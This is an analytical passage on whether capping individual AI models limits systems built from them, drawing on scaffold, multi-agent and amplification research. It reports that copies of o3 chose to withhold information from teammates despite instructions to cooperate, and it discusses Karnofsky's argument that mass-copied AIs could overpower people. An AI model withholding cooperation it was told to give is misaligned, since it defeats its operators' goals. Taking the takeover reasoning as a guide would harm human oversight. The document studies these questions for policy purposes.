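Models may also work together badly. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this with a game in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds. Each starts with its own share of 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. The agents can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like. An agent that sends a piece keeps a copy but earns nothing for sharing. The instructions tell every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

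A simple program that requests everything it needs and sends everything others ask for completes about 204 tasks. Ten copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 78.9% of that total, and ten copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached 64.7%. o3-mini reached 50.4%, but the more capable o3 reached only 16.9%. Across the eight models, general capability had almost no correlation with the result, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

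To find out why teams failed, Yadav and colleagues used software to automate each half of the exchange in turn. When the software answered every request, o3 reached 94.9% of perfect play, so it could ask for the right pieces and submit its tasks. When the software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15.2%. In their private reasoning, the agents often explicitly decided to withhold information. The researchers conclude that o3 understood the game and chose not to share, although they acknowledge that a model's stated reasoning may not cause its behaviour.

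The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It answered 94.6% of requests in the ordinary game, yet its score fell from 50.4% to 17.2% when the software took over the requests. The software asks every holder for every missing piece, so o3-mini may have failed to keep up with the volume of requests.

Simple changes to the game helped a good deal. Giving the sender a small bonus improved the teams that had withheld information, and explaining the best strategy roughly doubled the scores of models whose main problem had been mistakes. A regulator therefore can't count on poor cooperation to limit a system's capabilities, because a developer may be able to fix it with a few lines of instructions.

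*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on small mazes. Two agents each received a copy of the same maze with about half the squares hidden, and they had to agree on every move. Most models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when one agent received both half-maps. The paired agents also had to agree on how to describe the maze. In one failed attempt, one agent gave coordinates with the row first and the other read them with the column first, so they disagreed about where the walls were.

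A strong partner helped but didn't fully make up for a weak one, even though the strong partner could veto any move. When o3 worked with gpt-4.1-mini, the pair averaged 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second, on a scale where 1 is a complete solution. The model that spoke first usually chose how the pair would describe the maze, and o3 did this more clearly. Davidson and colleagues suggest having the stronger model write the opening messages before the weaker one takes over, which closed much of the gap.

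Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* similarly reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. Such failures limit what teams add, but a developer who finds that one agent does better can use it alone, unless there is too much information for one agent to handle or the information belongs to different organisations that won't pool it.

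### Which models are worth adding

A model that performs well alone may add little to a team. In *Compositional RL*, Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) call a model's contribution to a system its *compositional strength*. They base it on the *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory that averages how much a member adds when it joins the group, across every order in which the members could join. Computing it exactly for eight models would mean testing 256 groups, so they estimate it by how much the full system's score falls when one model is removed, which takes only nine tests for all eight models.

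The earlier routing example shows how solo and compositional strength can differ. Model B had the lowest average of the three models, but removing it from the router lowers the system's score from 95 to 83.3, while removing A or C lowers it only to 86.7. B contributes the most because neither of the others is good at chemistry. If two models had identical skills, removing either one would not lower the system's score, however good they were.

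Feng and colleagues measured solo strength and compositional strength in five groups of models, using 12 methods of combining them and 12 data sets. They sorted the methods into three types (routing, discussion between agents, and joint training), which gave 15 pairings of group and method type. In 12 of these, solo strength had no statistically significant relationship with compositional strength. In the other three, the correlation was at most 0.29. Groups of large general-purpose models showed no significant relationship in any of their pairings.

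This finding is probably due partly to how similar the models in a group are. If they all have roughly the same ability, their individual scores differ little, and overlap in their skills matters more. The finding therefore doesn't mean that a very weak model is as useful as a strong one. But a regulator couldn't tell from individual scores which of the models under the same cap would add most to a larger system.

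Developers can also train a model to be a better team member. Feng and colleagues placed Qwen 3.6 27B in a system with three larger models, whose weights they kept fixed, and rewarded it for the system's answer instead of its own. This raised the system's score by an average of 4.0 to 5.4 points, depending on how the models worked together, and produced the best result in 21 of 24 tests. Rewarding the model for its own answers sometimes improved its solo performance while making the system worse.

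## How much can a scaffold add to a fixed model?

Voting raised one model's score on school arithmetic by 17.9 points, and the AI co-mathematician scored 29 points higher than its underlying model on research problems. We can't tell from these figures which scaffold added more, because a point is harder to gain on one test than on the other, and the two studies used different models and budgets. Comparing scaffolds requires either a common unit or an experiment that changes only the scaffold.

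### Counting gains in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed such a unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply a model's training compute to reach the same score without the improvement. If a model trained with compute *C* and given a scaffold scores as well as a bare model trained with *C*′, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

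One of Davidson and colleagues' cases is LATS, a scaffold that has a model write a program several ways, test each version, reflect on the failures and continue from the most promising attempt. GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with a basic prompt on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train, so on this test LATS helped GPT-3.5 more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have. However, each problem took about 80 times as much compute to run, because LATS made five attempts at each of up to eight stages and called the model twice per attempt. A cap on training compute set just above GPT-3.5's level would have allowed a system that beat GPT-4 on this test.

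Most of the methods in the survey improved performance as much as using over 5 times the training compute would, and some as much as over 20 times. Epoch AI's summary gives a headline range of 5 to 20 times, at less than 1% of the cost of training. That cost excludes the extra computing needed to run the improved system, which in some cases rose about a hundredfold. Many of the methods also retrain the model briefly, so they aren't purely scaffolds. Because such methods keep appearing after a model's release, Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety margin below any dangerous level of capability.

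A compute-equivalent gain applies to one kind of task, whereas more training tends to help with nearly all of them. Toolformer, a small model trained to use several tools, beat a model with 20 times its training compute on mathematics questions but gained nothing in translation, although one of its tools was a translator. Some of the estimates are also based on little data. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, LATS scored 39 points more than a simpler agent. Ten times the training compute had raised scores there by about 15 points, so the estimated gain is 10^(39/15), or about 400, based on only two data points.

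The survey is now history. It covers models up to GPT-4, and developers have since built much more elaborate scaffolds.

### Changing only the scaffold

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) studied current models using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on eight benchmarks, including programming, web browsing and scientific work. The leaderboard typically runs each model with two scaffolds per benchmark, one general-purpose and one built for that benchmark. In the most extreme cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that technical progress cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so switching to the specialised scaffold in these cases is worth roughly two years of progress in models.

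In the same study, cost and choice of benchmark together explained about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the scaffold's identity improved the prediction more than adding the model's identity did.

This doesn't show that scaffolds matter more than models in general. The share of variation that models explain depends on how much the models in the sample differ, and these 18 were all leading models when they were released. If the sample had included a model from 2020, the choice of model would have explained much more. The calculation also holds cost constant, so it concerns what a given budget buys, not the best achievable score. Under a cap, however, the leading models would probably cluster just below the limit, and scaffolds would then account for more of the difference between systems.

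The same scaffold change can help one model and harm another. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, switching to a specialised scaffold raised some models' accuracy and lowered others'. On a scientific programming benchmark, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code made models more accurate and cheaper to run.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a controlled experiment with three scaffolds, five models and three attempts at each of 139 questions. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, has the model alternate between thinking and using tools in a single loop. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all run by the same model. The third has the model write a full plan and then carry it out.

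Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a difference of 28 points. These figures exclude runs that failed because of a software error on the provider's side. If Starace counts those runs as wrong answers, the largest gap between scaffolds for Opus falls to 14 points.

Some of the difference may also come from the tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds both had the same web search tool and text editor, so comparing those two isolates the effect of how the work is organised. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86.0% of the harder questions with the plan-first scaffold and 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater. But Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, answered only 22.6% of the easier questions with the plan-first scaffold, about half of what it managed with its best scaffold.

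Extra computation doesn't explain these gains. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, while the other two scaffolds averaged about nine and six and produced less text. A developer may therefore get a more capable system for less money. Many of the teams of agents, by contrast, used far more tokens.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. For the three Anthropic models, this held on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but not on the harder ones, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. Opus already did well on the easier questions with any scaffold, so it had little left to gain. The pattern may not hold for other companies' models, since GPT-5.5 varied by only about six points on the harder questions. Starace also ran every model with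 reasoning mode off, and a model that plans at length by itself may need less help from a scaffold.

### Scaffolds written by stronger models

People designed the scaffolds in those comparisons, but in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had AI models write them. The scaffolds were for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model whose weights stayed fixed. The test combined four benchmarks of *theory of mind*, with 3,900 questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. Each builder model saw 195 questions with their answers, and could write instructions, rules or ordinary code, then test and revise them.

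| System | Score (out of 1) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 0.488 |
| GPT-5.4, a larger model, alone | 0.619 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, scaffold by GPT-5.4-mini | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, scaffold by Claude Opus 4.7 on low effort | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, scaffold by Claude Opus 4.7 on its highest effort | 0.856 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, scaffold by GPT-5.5 | 0.875 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, scaffold by people | 0.939 |

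The rows for model-built scaffolds are averages over several runs. All 57 runs scored higher than GPT-5.4-mini did alone. Their average score was 0.763, and the best was 0.912.

Much of the improvement came from answering questions with code or fixed rules instead of GPT-5.4-mini. In one of the four benchmarks, for example, the answer depends on whether a character saw something change, and a program can often detect this from the wording. In the best run, code or fixed rules answered 86% of all the questions. In one run with a scaffold by Opus 4.7, they answered nearly all of them, and the system still scored 0.879. GPT-5.4-mini contributed almost nothing to that result, because Opus had worked out the task in advance and written a program of about a thousand lines to answer the questions.

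A scaffold can transfer ability from an uncapped model to a system that runs only a capped one. A company might keep a stronger model private, use it to write scaffolds, and release only the scaffolds. They would still work if the company later deleted the stronger model. Scaffolds are also much easier to copy than a large model's weights. Gundlach and colleagues note that the scaffold behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked by accident in March. Testing only the capped model would not reveal the added ability.

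Having a stronger model build the scaffold helped but wasn't essential. The scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself raised its score by 0.193, half the gain from GPT-5.5's scaffolds, and the human-designed scaffold beat them all. An uncapped model may therefore matter mainly because it writes good scaffolds quickly for many different tasks.

A scaffold can most easily supply a procedure that someone can write down in advance. On one theory-of-mind benchmark, the eight best scaffolds correctly answered 99.9% of the simplest questions, but only 70.0% of those about what one character thinks another thinks, and so on, four levels deep. Such tests have regular wording and short answers, so written procedures probably help more with them than with open-ended research.

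*Continual-ARC* (2026) reports a failed transfer between models. With expert guidance, a model called GLM solved 98% of a long series of puzzles, saving programs and notes as it went. Access to everything GLM had saved did not measurably help a Qwen model solve new puzzles built from the same basic operations. The scaffold itself hurt the untrained Qwen's performance: it solved 18 of 100 new puzzles with the scaffold and 31 in a simpler loop. Qian and colleagues' scaffolds could often produce the answer to a new question directly, whereas Qwen had to work out which of GLM's programs applied and adapt them.

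### One model, two scores

The puzzles in that study come from ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that the ARC Prize organisation designs to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the second version, ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The solver gets two guesses.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that an independent researcher built around commercial models. For each puzzle, the system collects up to 29 answers from models that work with the grids as text, as images or through code. Three judge models then read all the reasoning together. Each judge gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, and the two answers with the most points become the guesses. The system solved seven more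 test items with judging than with a majority vote, because the right answer to a hard puzzle often comes from only a few attempts.

In February 2026, the system scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle, while the best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%. Newer systems overtook it within days. Because the budgets weren't matched, the 18.7-point lead doesn't measure the effect of the design alone. Still, one person who couldn't train a frontier model briefly held the record by combining models that anyone could buy.

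ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with simple video games that come without instructions. A player has to discover the controls and the goal, and scores more for finishing in fewer actions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, said official scores would not use a harness, because a designer could write strategies for these games into the harness and make a model look more generally intelligent than it is. But a game lasts hundreds of turns, so some software has to decide what the model remembers from one turn to the next.

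OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the benchmark's official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had long records summarised instead of cut, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

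When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses on private games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. The table gives the scores and the cost of each test, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

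| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, and it cost less to run. The adapter gave it no new tools and no hints about the games.

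TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the same harness, so the new model was a large advance in itself.

It's debatable whether the adapter added ability or only let the model use ability it already had. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly, but we wouldn't say that curing the forgetfulness taught them the game. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and now reports both scores. The higher score is the relevant one for a cap, because developers can run Astra with its memory intact. A regulator who relied on the 62.7% score would underestimate what the model can do.

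Tools can apparently do for an older model what the adapter did for Astra. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with a command line and file tools, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The gap isn't entirely due to the tools, because the higher score is a vendor's own result on the 25 public games, which are easier than the official ones and visible to scaffold designers. The agent wrote 734 scripts while playing. Its memory follows *PRO-LONG* (2026), a scaffold that saves every move to a log, which the agent searches with code. In that paper's tests, this simple design came within two to four points of the strongest earlier scaffolds and used about a fifth of the tokens.

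### Parts that interfere with one another

Adding more parts to a scaffold doesn't always help. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common parts (planning, tool use, memory, step-by-step reasoning and self-reflection). On HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five parts. On GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, it solved 43% of problems with tools, reasoning and reflection, and 24% with all five. Measured by the Shapley value, tools supplied about 70% of the parts' total effect on HotpotQA, and planning lowered the score on average.

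The best score among 31 combinations tested on 100 questions will be partly due to luck. But tools alone beat the full set in eight of ten repeated runs on HotpotQA. The model could also write only 256 tokens per step, and the added instructions may have competed for that limited space.

Extra scaffold parts seem to hurt larger models less. Adding self-reflection on top of tools hurt the 8-billion-parameter model but helped the 70-billion-parameter version. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 0.395 and 0.398 on HotpotQA with every combination tried, so the extra parts made almost no difference.

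Interference between a scaffold's parts offers a regulator little protection, because a developer can test combinations and leave out the parts that lower performance. It also makes examination harder, because an examiner who turns on every available part may see a lower score than the developer gets from one or two.

Scaffolds can also fit one benchmark and fail elsewhere. Gundlach and colleagues suspect this of some of the specialised scaffolds in their data. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, had models build their own scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3, play five games with them and revise the code twice. Scores across 27 attempts ranged from zero to nearly perfect. Even when a scaffold performed well, later revisions did not reliably transfer to other games or preserve what already worked. Self-improvement can still help on familiar games. *Rethinking the Evaluation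 of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports that evolving the scaffold had clear benefits over giving a fixed one repeated attempts on the public games.

Poor generalisation matters less to a regulator than to a customer choosing an assistant, because a scaffold that helps with only one task still defeats the cap if the cap was meant to prevent that task.

### When no better model arrives

New models often make old scaffolds unnecessary. In 2022, prompting a model to reason step by step improved its performance on several benchmarks as much as increasing its training compute more than ninefold. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains with later models, and current reasoning models reason step by step without being prompted. In the theory-of-mind tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.761 without any scaffold, almost exactly the average for GPT-5.4-mini with one. Scaffolds still raised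 Gemini's average to 0.871, but nearly all of that gain came from the benchmark that is easiest to turn into rules. In nine of 20 comparisons, scaffolds lowered Gemini's benchmark score.

Scaffold gains are temporary only because better models keep arriving, so a cap on models cannot ignore them. If a cap had allowed GPT-5.4-mini and forbidden Gemini 3.5 Flash, developers could have matched Gemini's average score by writing scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, and no new model would have made that work obsolete. Companies that now spend heavily on training would have a strong reason to spend on scaffolds instead.

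It's unclear how far such improvements could accumulate. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain important or become more so, but their data don't cover enough time to show a trend. They also think developers may soon settle on the best available designs and make little progress after that.

Older evidence suggests that improvements overlap. Davidson and colleagues describe six successive refinements to AlphaCode, an early system for programming contests. Together the refinements, some of them in training, were worth a factor of about 6. Six independent improvements worth 5 each would have multiplied to more than 15,000, but refinements that correct the same mistakes can't all count in full. With the refinements in place, generating a thousand times as many attempts was worth a further factor of more than 100. A cap on models wouldn't stop developers from buying that much computing.

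A shortage of skilled designers probably wouldn't slow them down either. In the theory-of-mind tests, Opus 4.7 wrote much better scaffolds when it spent more effort on them. A cap at human-expert level would allow models at least as good as Opus 4.7, and developers could run many copies of them. The copies would still need graded examples or some other check to tell a better scaffold from a worse one, and the failed revisions on ARC-AGI-3 show that a few practice games may not be enough.

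Developers could also train a capped model to use its scaffold, as Zhang and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B. In *Continual-ARC*, training raised Qwen's score on new puzzles from 18 to about 50 out of 100. Qwen learned something about the puzzles as well as how to use the scaffold, so testing the model without its scaffold might detect part of the change. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic gains an advantage by developing Claude and Claude Code together.

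At present, a developer who finds a useful scaffold has good reason to train its behaviour into the next model, because that makes the system simpler and usually cheaper. Under a cap on models, that training could push the model over the limit, so the developer would have a reason to leave the ability in the scaffold, where a test of the model alone would not detect it.

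## Can many human-level AIs together amount to a superhuman one?

The teams in the controlled experiments had at most about ten members, whereas Plan A describes millions or billions of AIs. The arguments that so many human-level AIs could together surpass any human come mostly from theory. The main argument against comes from companies and other groups of people, which do some things far better than their members and other things no better. Some direct evidence also comes from people who solved problems in short turns and, since 2026, from developers who run thousands of AI agents at once.

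### Copies that consult copies

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives the most general form of the case in *Capability amplification*. He starts with an AI that follows a policy A (a rule that picks an action for each observation) and asks how to use that AI to implement a better policy, A⁺. The developer may run and copy any number of agents that follow A, give them tools and add human thought. A⁺ can be inefficient, and Christiano expects it to take a huge amount of computing and time. A coding agent that calls one model two hundred times to make a repair is a small-scale example.

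A policy is *reachable* from A if a chain of such improvements leads to it. An *obstruction* splits all policies into a lower and a higher group, where no policy in the lower group, even when amplified, is as good as any in the higher group. If there were an obstruction just above the level of human experts, a cap on models would automatically cap every system built from them. Christiano wants an amplification method with as few obstructions as possible, ideally none.

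His thought experiment *HCH*, short for "humans consulting HCH", takes the idea to its limit. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. If each copy works for an hour and asks ten questions, and the consultations go six levels down, the first Hugh's answer draws on about 1.1 million hours of work, or more than 500 working years, although no copy is cleverer than he is.

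Supporters hope that such a tree would be about as good as one person thinking for a very long time. Others see no reason to expect this. Someone who works on a problem for years learns from it, while every copy of Hugh starts with only the information in the question. The tree can replace years of learning only if the copies can write down what they learn in a form the next copy can understand within the hour.

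Christiano's full plan avoids the enormous tree by training a new model after each round. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* describes the two steps. In amplification, a human works with many copies of a simple agent. In distillation, the developer trains a single, faster agent to do what that group did, and copies of the new agent then assist the human in the next round. With ten copies in each round, the human still consults only ten agents in round six, whereas reaching the same depth without distillation takes about a million consultations.

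A cap on models would forbid distillation once the new agent passed the limit. It would still allow the tree, but each further level would cost ten times as much as the one before, so the price of computing would limit how far amplification could go. If prices fell tenfold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate for a given level of performance, the same budget would pay for one more level every year.

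### Services, numbers and markets

Christiano's system is one large organisation working on one question. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from a looser collection of many AI services, each with a bounded task, than from one general agent. One service might design a circuit, another test it, and a third write the software that runs on it. Some services would develop new services, so the collection could take on new kinds of task even though each service was narrow.

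Such a collection could get around a cap on average ability the way the router in the earlier example does, but with thousands of specialists instead of two or three. A cap on each skill would be harder to get around.

Holden Karnofsky argued from numbers and speed instead of specialisation. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he argued that AIs would not have to be smarter than people to overpower them. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. For example, if training takes 10³⁰ operations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ per second, the computing used in training would be enough to run about 320 million copies for a year.

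A cap on models doesn't reduce that number and may increase it, because a developer who can't use its computers to train a better model can use them to run more copies of the permitted one. But hundreds of millions of workers outperform a single worker only on tasks they can divide among themselves. Karnofsky's argument is strongest for threats that depend on the quantity of skilled labour, such as attacks on many computer networks at once, and weaker for a scientific problem that no expert has been able to solve.

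The patchwork AGI hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues combines elements of both arguments. They suggest that general intelligence may emerge from specialised agents trading in a market that nobody designed as a whole. A leading general model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses have reason to buy cheaper specialists and software that assigns work to them. Shared communication standards let an agent find and pay others with the skills it lacks. The group may also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and people did only narrow or physical jobs.

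AI agents would probably cooperate more easily than employees do, because they can exchange information very fast and many may be copies of one model. A coordinator can also deal with every agent directly, without layers of managers. The group's abilities might therefore grow gradually with its size, or jump when somebody introduces a better coordinator. Tests of the individual agents would miss such a jump, because the agents themselves would not have changed.

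Their example, a financial report that several specialised agents produce together, supports only part of this. One modern agent with all of those agents' tools can attempt the whole report, as single agents did with similar tasks in the controlled team experiments. Dividing such work does help, but an ordinary analyst can do each part.

Tomašev and colleagues define AGI as a system that can perform any task that humans routinely perform. By that definition, a patchwork AGI made of weaker agents would match the range of human abilities but need not exceed human skill in any of them. If each agent were as good as an expert in its own field, combining them in the same way would produce a system with expert skill in every field. No person has expertise that broad, but some expert could still have given each of the system's answers.

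### What a company cannot do

Companies already combine thousands of human-level minds. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* places them closest to what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, although no existing company meets his definition.

In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, divides tasks by how well they can be split among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. He contrasts this with a hypothetical company the size of Microsoft that had to play the board game Go in 2010. It could let its strongest player choose the moves, but it would probably not play much better than that player, so it would lose to the world champion.

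Robert Miles gives a similar example in the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, from the computer game StarCraft, where a team of reasonably good players who jointly control one army will lose to a single very good player. Miles suspects that business strategy works the same way, and that companies that outsmart their rivals usually do so because a few unusually clever people make the decisions. Yudkowsky goes further and argues that companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee.

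The Go example depends on a step that no member of the company can take. If nobody can see that a certain move is the best one, adding more people with the same blind spot doesn't help, and copies of one AI model are especially likely to share blind spots. Even if one attempt in a million produced the right move, somebody would still have to recognise it, and Go has no quick test for a good move.

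The example assumes that the company has to choose each move itself. Given a few years, a company could instead build a program that plays better than its staff, as Deep Blue's programmers did in chess. Google DeepMind did this in Go with AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. Its developers replaced the task of finding good moves by insight with a long engineering project, which a group can divide among its members. So the company analogy is a reason to expect limits on what a group of capped AIs can work out directly, but not on what it can build.

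Yudkowsky also notes that companies are no faster than their employees, since "speed does not parallelize". Suppose that 10% of a project has to be done in sequence and the rest divides perfectly. A hundred people finish it 9.2 times as fast as one person, and a million people only 10 times as fast. A million AIs that each think ten times as fast as a person finish it 100 times as fast as one person. A population of AIs can therefore work faster than any human company could, even if no individual AI gets better at its work.

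The Arbital essay lists several advantages that a superintelligent AI would have over a company. It could improve its own basic algorithms, think faster, solve problems that need one large mind instead of many small ones, and run copies that cooperate perfectly. A strict cap on models would rule out a larger mind and any new algorithm that took the model past the limit, but the developer could still use faster hardware and more copies. Those copies wouldn't automatically cooperate perfectly, though. Yadav and colleagues found that copies of o3 withheld information from one another.

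### Kasparov against 50,000 people

Yudkowsky and Miles both cite a 1999 chess game. Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated player in the world, played White against anyone who wanted to vote on Black's moves on a Microsoft website. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. The game lasted four months, at one move a day, and Kasparov won after 62 moves.

In *Kasparov versus the World*, Michael Nielsen considers the same game a success for the crowd. He argues that the World Team played better than any of its members could have alone, and arguably better than anyone in history except Kasparov at his peak. Kasparov said he put more effort into the game than into any other in his career, and often couldn't tell who was winning. He also had the advantage of reading his opponents' public discussions.

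Voting by itself doesn't explain the result, since the former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd of voters in 1996. For the later game, Microsoft set up a discussion forum and appointed four teenage experts to recommend moves. One of them, the 15-year-old American women's champion Irina Krush, built a public *analysis tree*, a record of possible moves and replies with the best arguments for each. Stronger players began sending her their ideas. On move 10, she proposed a move that had never appeared in a recorded game, and 53% of the voters chose it. The team then followed her recommendation on every move up to the 50th, even when the other three experts agreed on a different one.

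The vote did protect the team from amateurs. On one move, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves. A chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay noted that a typical position has about 30 possible moves. If half the voters choose at random and the rest split evenly between two sensible moves, each sensible move gets more than 25% of the vote and each of the others less than 2%. Voting thus filters out scattered mistakes, but it doesn't identify the better of the two sensible moves. For that, the team relied on Krush's tree. The tree also gave thousands of people a shared record, so that they didn't keep analysing the same bad lines.

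The commenter doubts that the crowd contributed much. He credits Krush, the grandmaster Alexander Khalifman and the slow pace, which lets weaker players consult books and try moves on a real board. He finds opponents rated 1,000 points below him hard to beat at one move a day, though he can beat them blindfolded at normal speed. He estimates that Kasparov was rated only 300 to 400 points above Krush and about 150 above Khalifman. By the usual rating formula, Krush would take 9% to 15% of the points in normal games against Kasparov, and Khalifman about 30%. Nielsen replied that many people had made small contributions and that Krush had combined them.

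Accounts differ on how the team lost. Physics Today's *Reinventing Discovery* blames move 51, which it says the team chose after someone had compromised the voting system. Microsoft said that vote-stuffing mattered only on move 59. Later computer analysis of every seven-piece position proved that Black could still have drawn until move 54. The team had become strong by relying on Krush as its coordinator, and on move 54 it followed her again and made the losing move. The other three experts had all recommended moves that would have held the draw.

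The game is some evidence that a well-organised group can exceed its members in depth as well as breadth. It isn't a clean test, because nobody had Krush play Kasparov alone, or had three grandmasters play him with a day for each move. The group also didn't surpass the best human. A cap at the level of top humans would allow thousands of AIs that each play as well as Kasparov, and we can't tell from a game between Kasparov and weaker players how much stronger such a group would be than its members.

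### People with ten minutes each

Before language models were good enough to test Christiano's idea, researchers tested it with people. Ought is a research organisation that studies *factored cognition*, which means solving hard problems by dividing them into small pieces that separate people can handle. Its *Progress update* (2018) describes experiments in which participants stood in for copies of an AI. Each participant had only a few minutes, partly because it is much easier to collect training data on what a person does in ten minutes than in ten years.

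The first experiments were structured like HCH. Groups of seven to ten people met online seven times, for an hour each time, mostly to answer reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Software called Mosaic showed each participant one question at a time, generally for 90 seconds. Participants could answer the question or split it into smaller ones for others.

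A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought expected the groups could have solved many or all of them with more time. It judged the method "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and blamed some of the difficulty on the time limit, which had made participants frantic. It planned to replace the time limit with a limit on how much text each person could read and write.

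In the second experiment, called Relay, programmers worked one after another. Each had ten minutes on a problem from Project Euler, a collection of puzzles that require mathematics and programming, and then passed on the notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. About 100 volunteers spent a total of 47 hours making 281 attempts at 40 problems, and they solved four of the problems.

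Goldhaber and Evans estimate in *Solving math problems by relay* that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem. The relay spent an average of 70 minutes on each, so it would have had little time to spare even if handovers were instant, and they took a lot of time. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. If a problem takes an hour of useful work and reading the notes takes five minutes of each ten-minute turn, the relay needs 12 people. If reading takes eight minutes, it needs 30.

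Errors also persisted from one turn to the next. The longest chain involved 41 players and almost seven hours of work. It failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code. Nobody found the mistake because ten minutes was too short to understand the whole program. Voting on each step, as in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, could have caught it only if several players had independently written the same piece of code.

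The participant with the ten-page document made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step that needed no knowledge of the wider problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Other players found it helpful to write tests for each part and spend some of their turn tidying the notes for the next person. Players solved one problem in three short turns.

Goldhaber and Evans do not conclude that dividing such work makes it impossible. The players had little practice, worked with strangers and varied widely in skill, and some could not have solved the problems even alone. The experiment also lacked a proper comparison with people working by themselves. Relay also differed from HCH because every player saw the whole problem instead of a self-contained piece. A failure could therefore come from the division of work, the choice of problems, the players or the software.

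Ought's researchers showed that the method has no limit in principle. One of them answered questions about two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. The software saved his steps and could then evaluate any other expression in the language without him. As with the Turing machine, this doesn't mean anybody will find the right steps for an unsolved problem.

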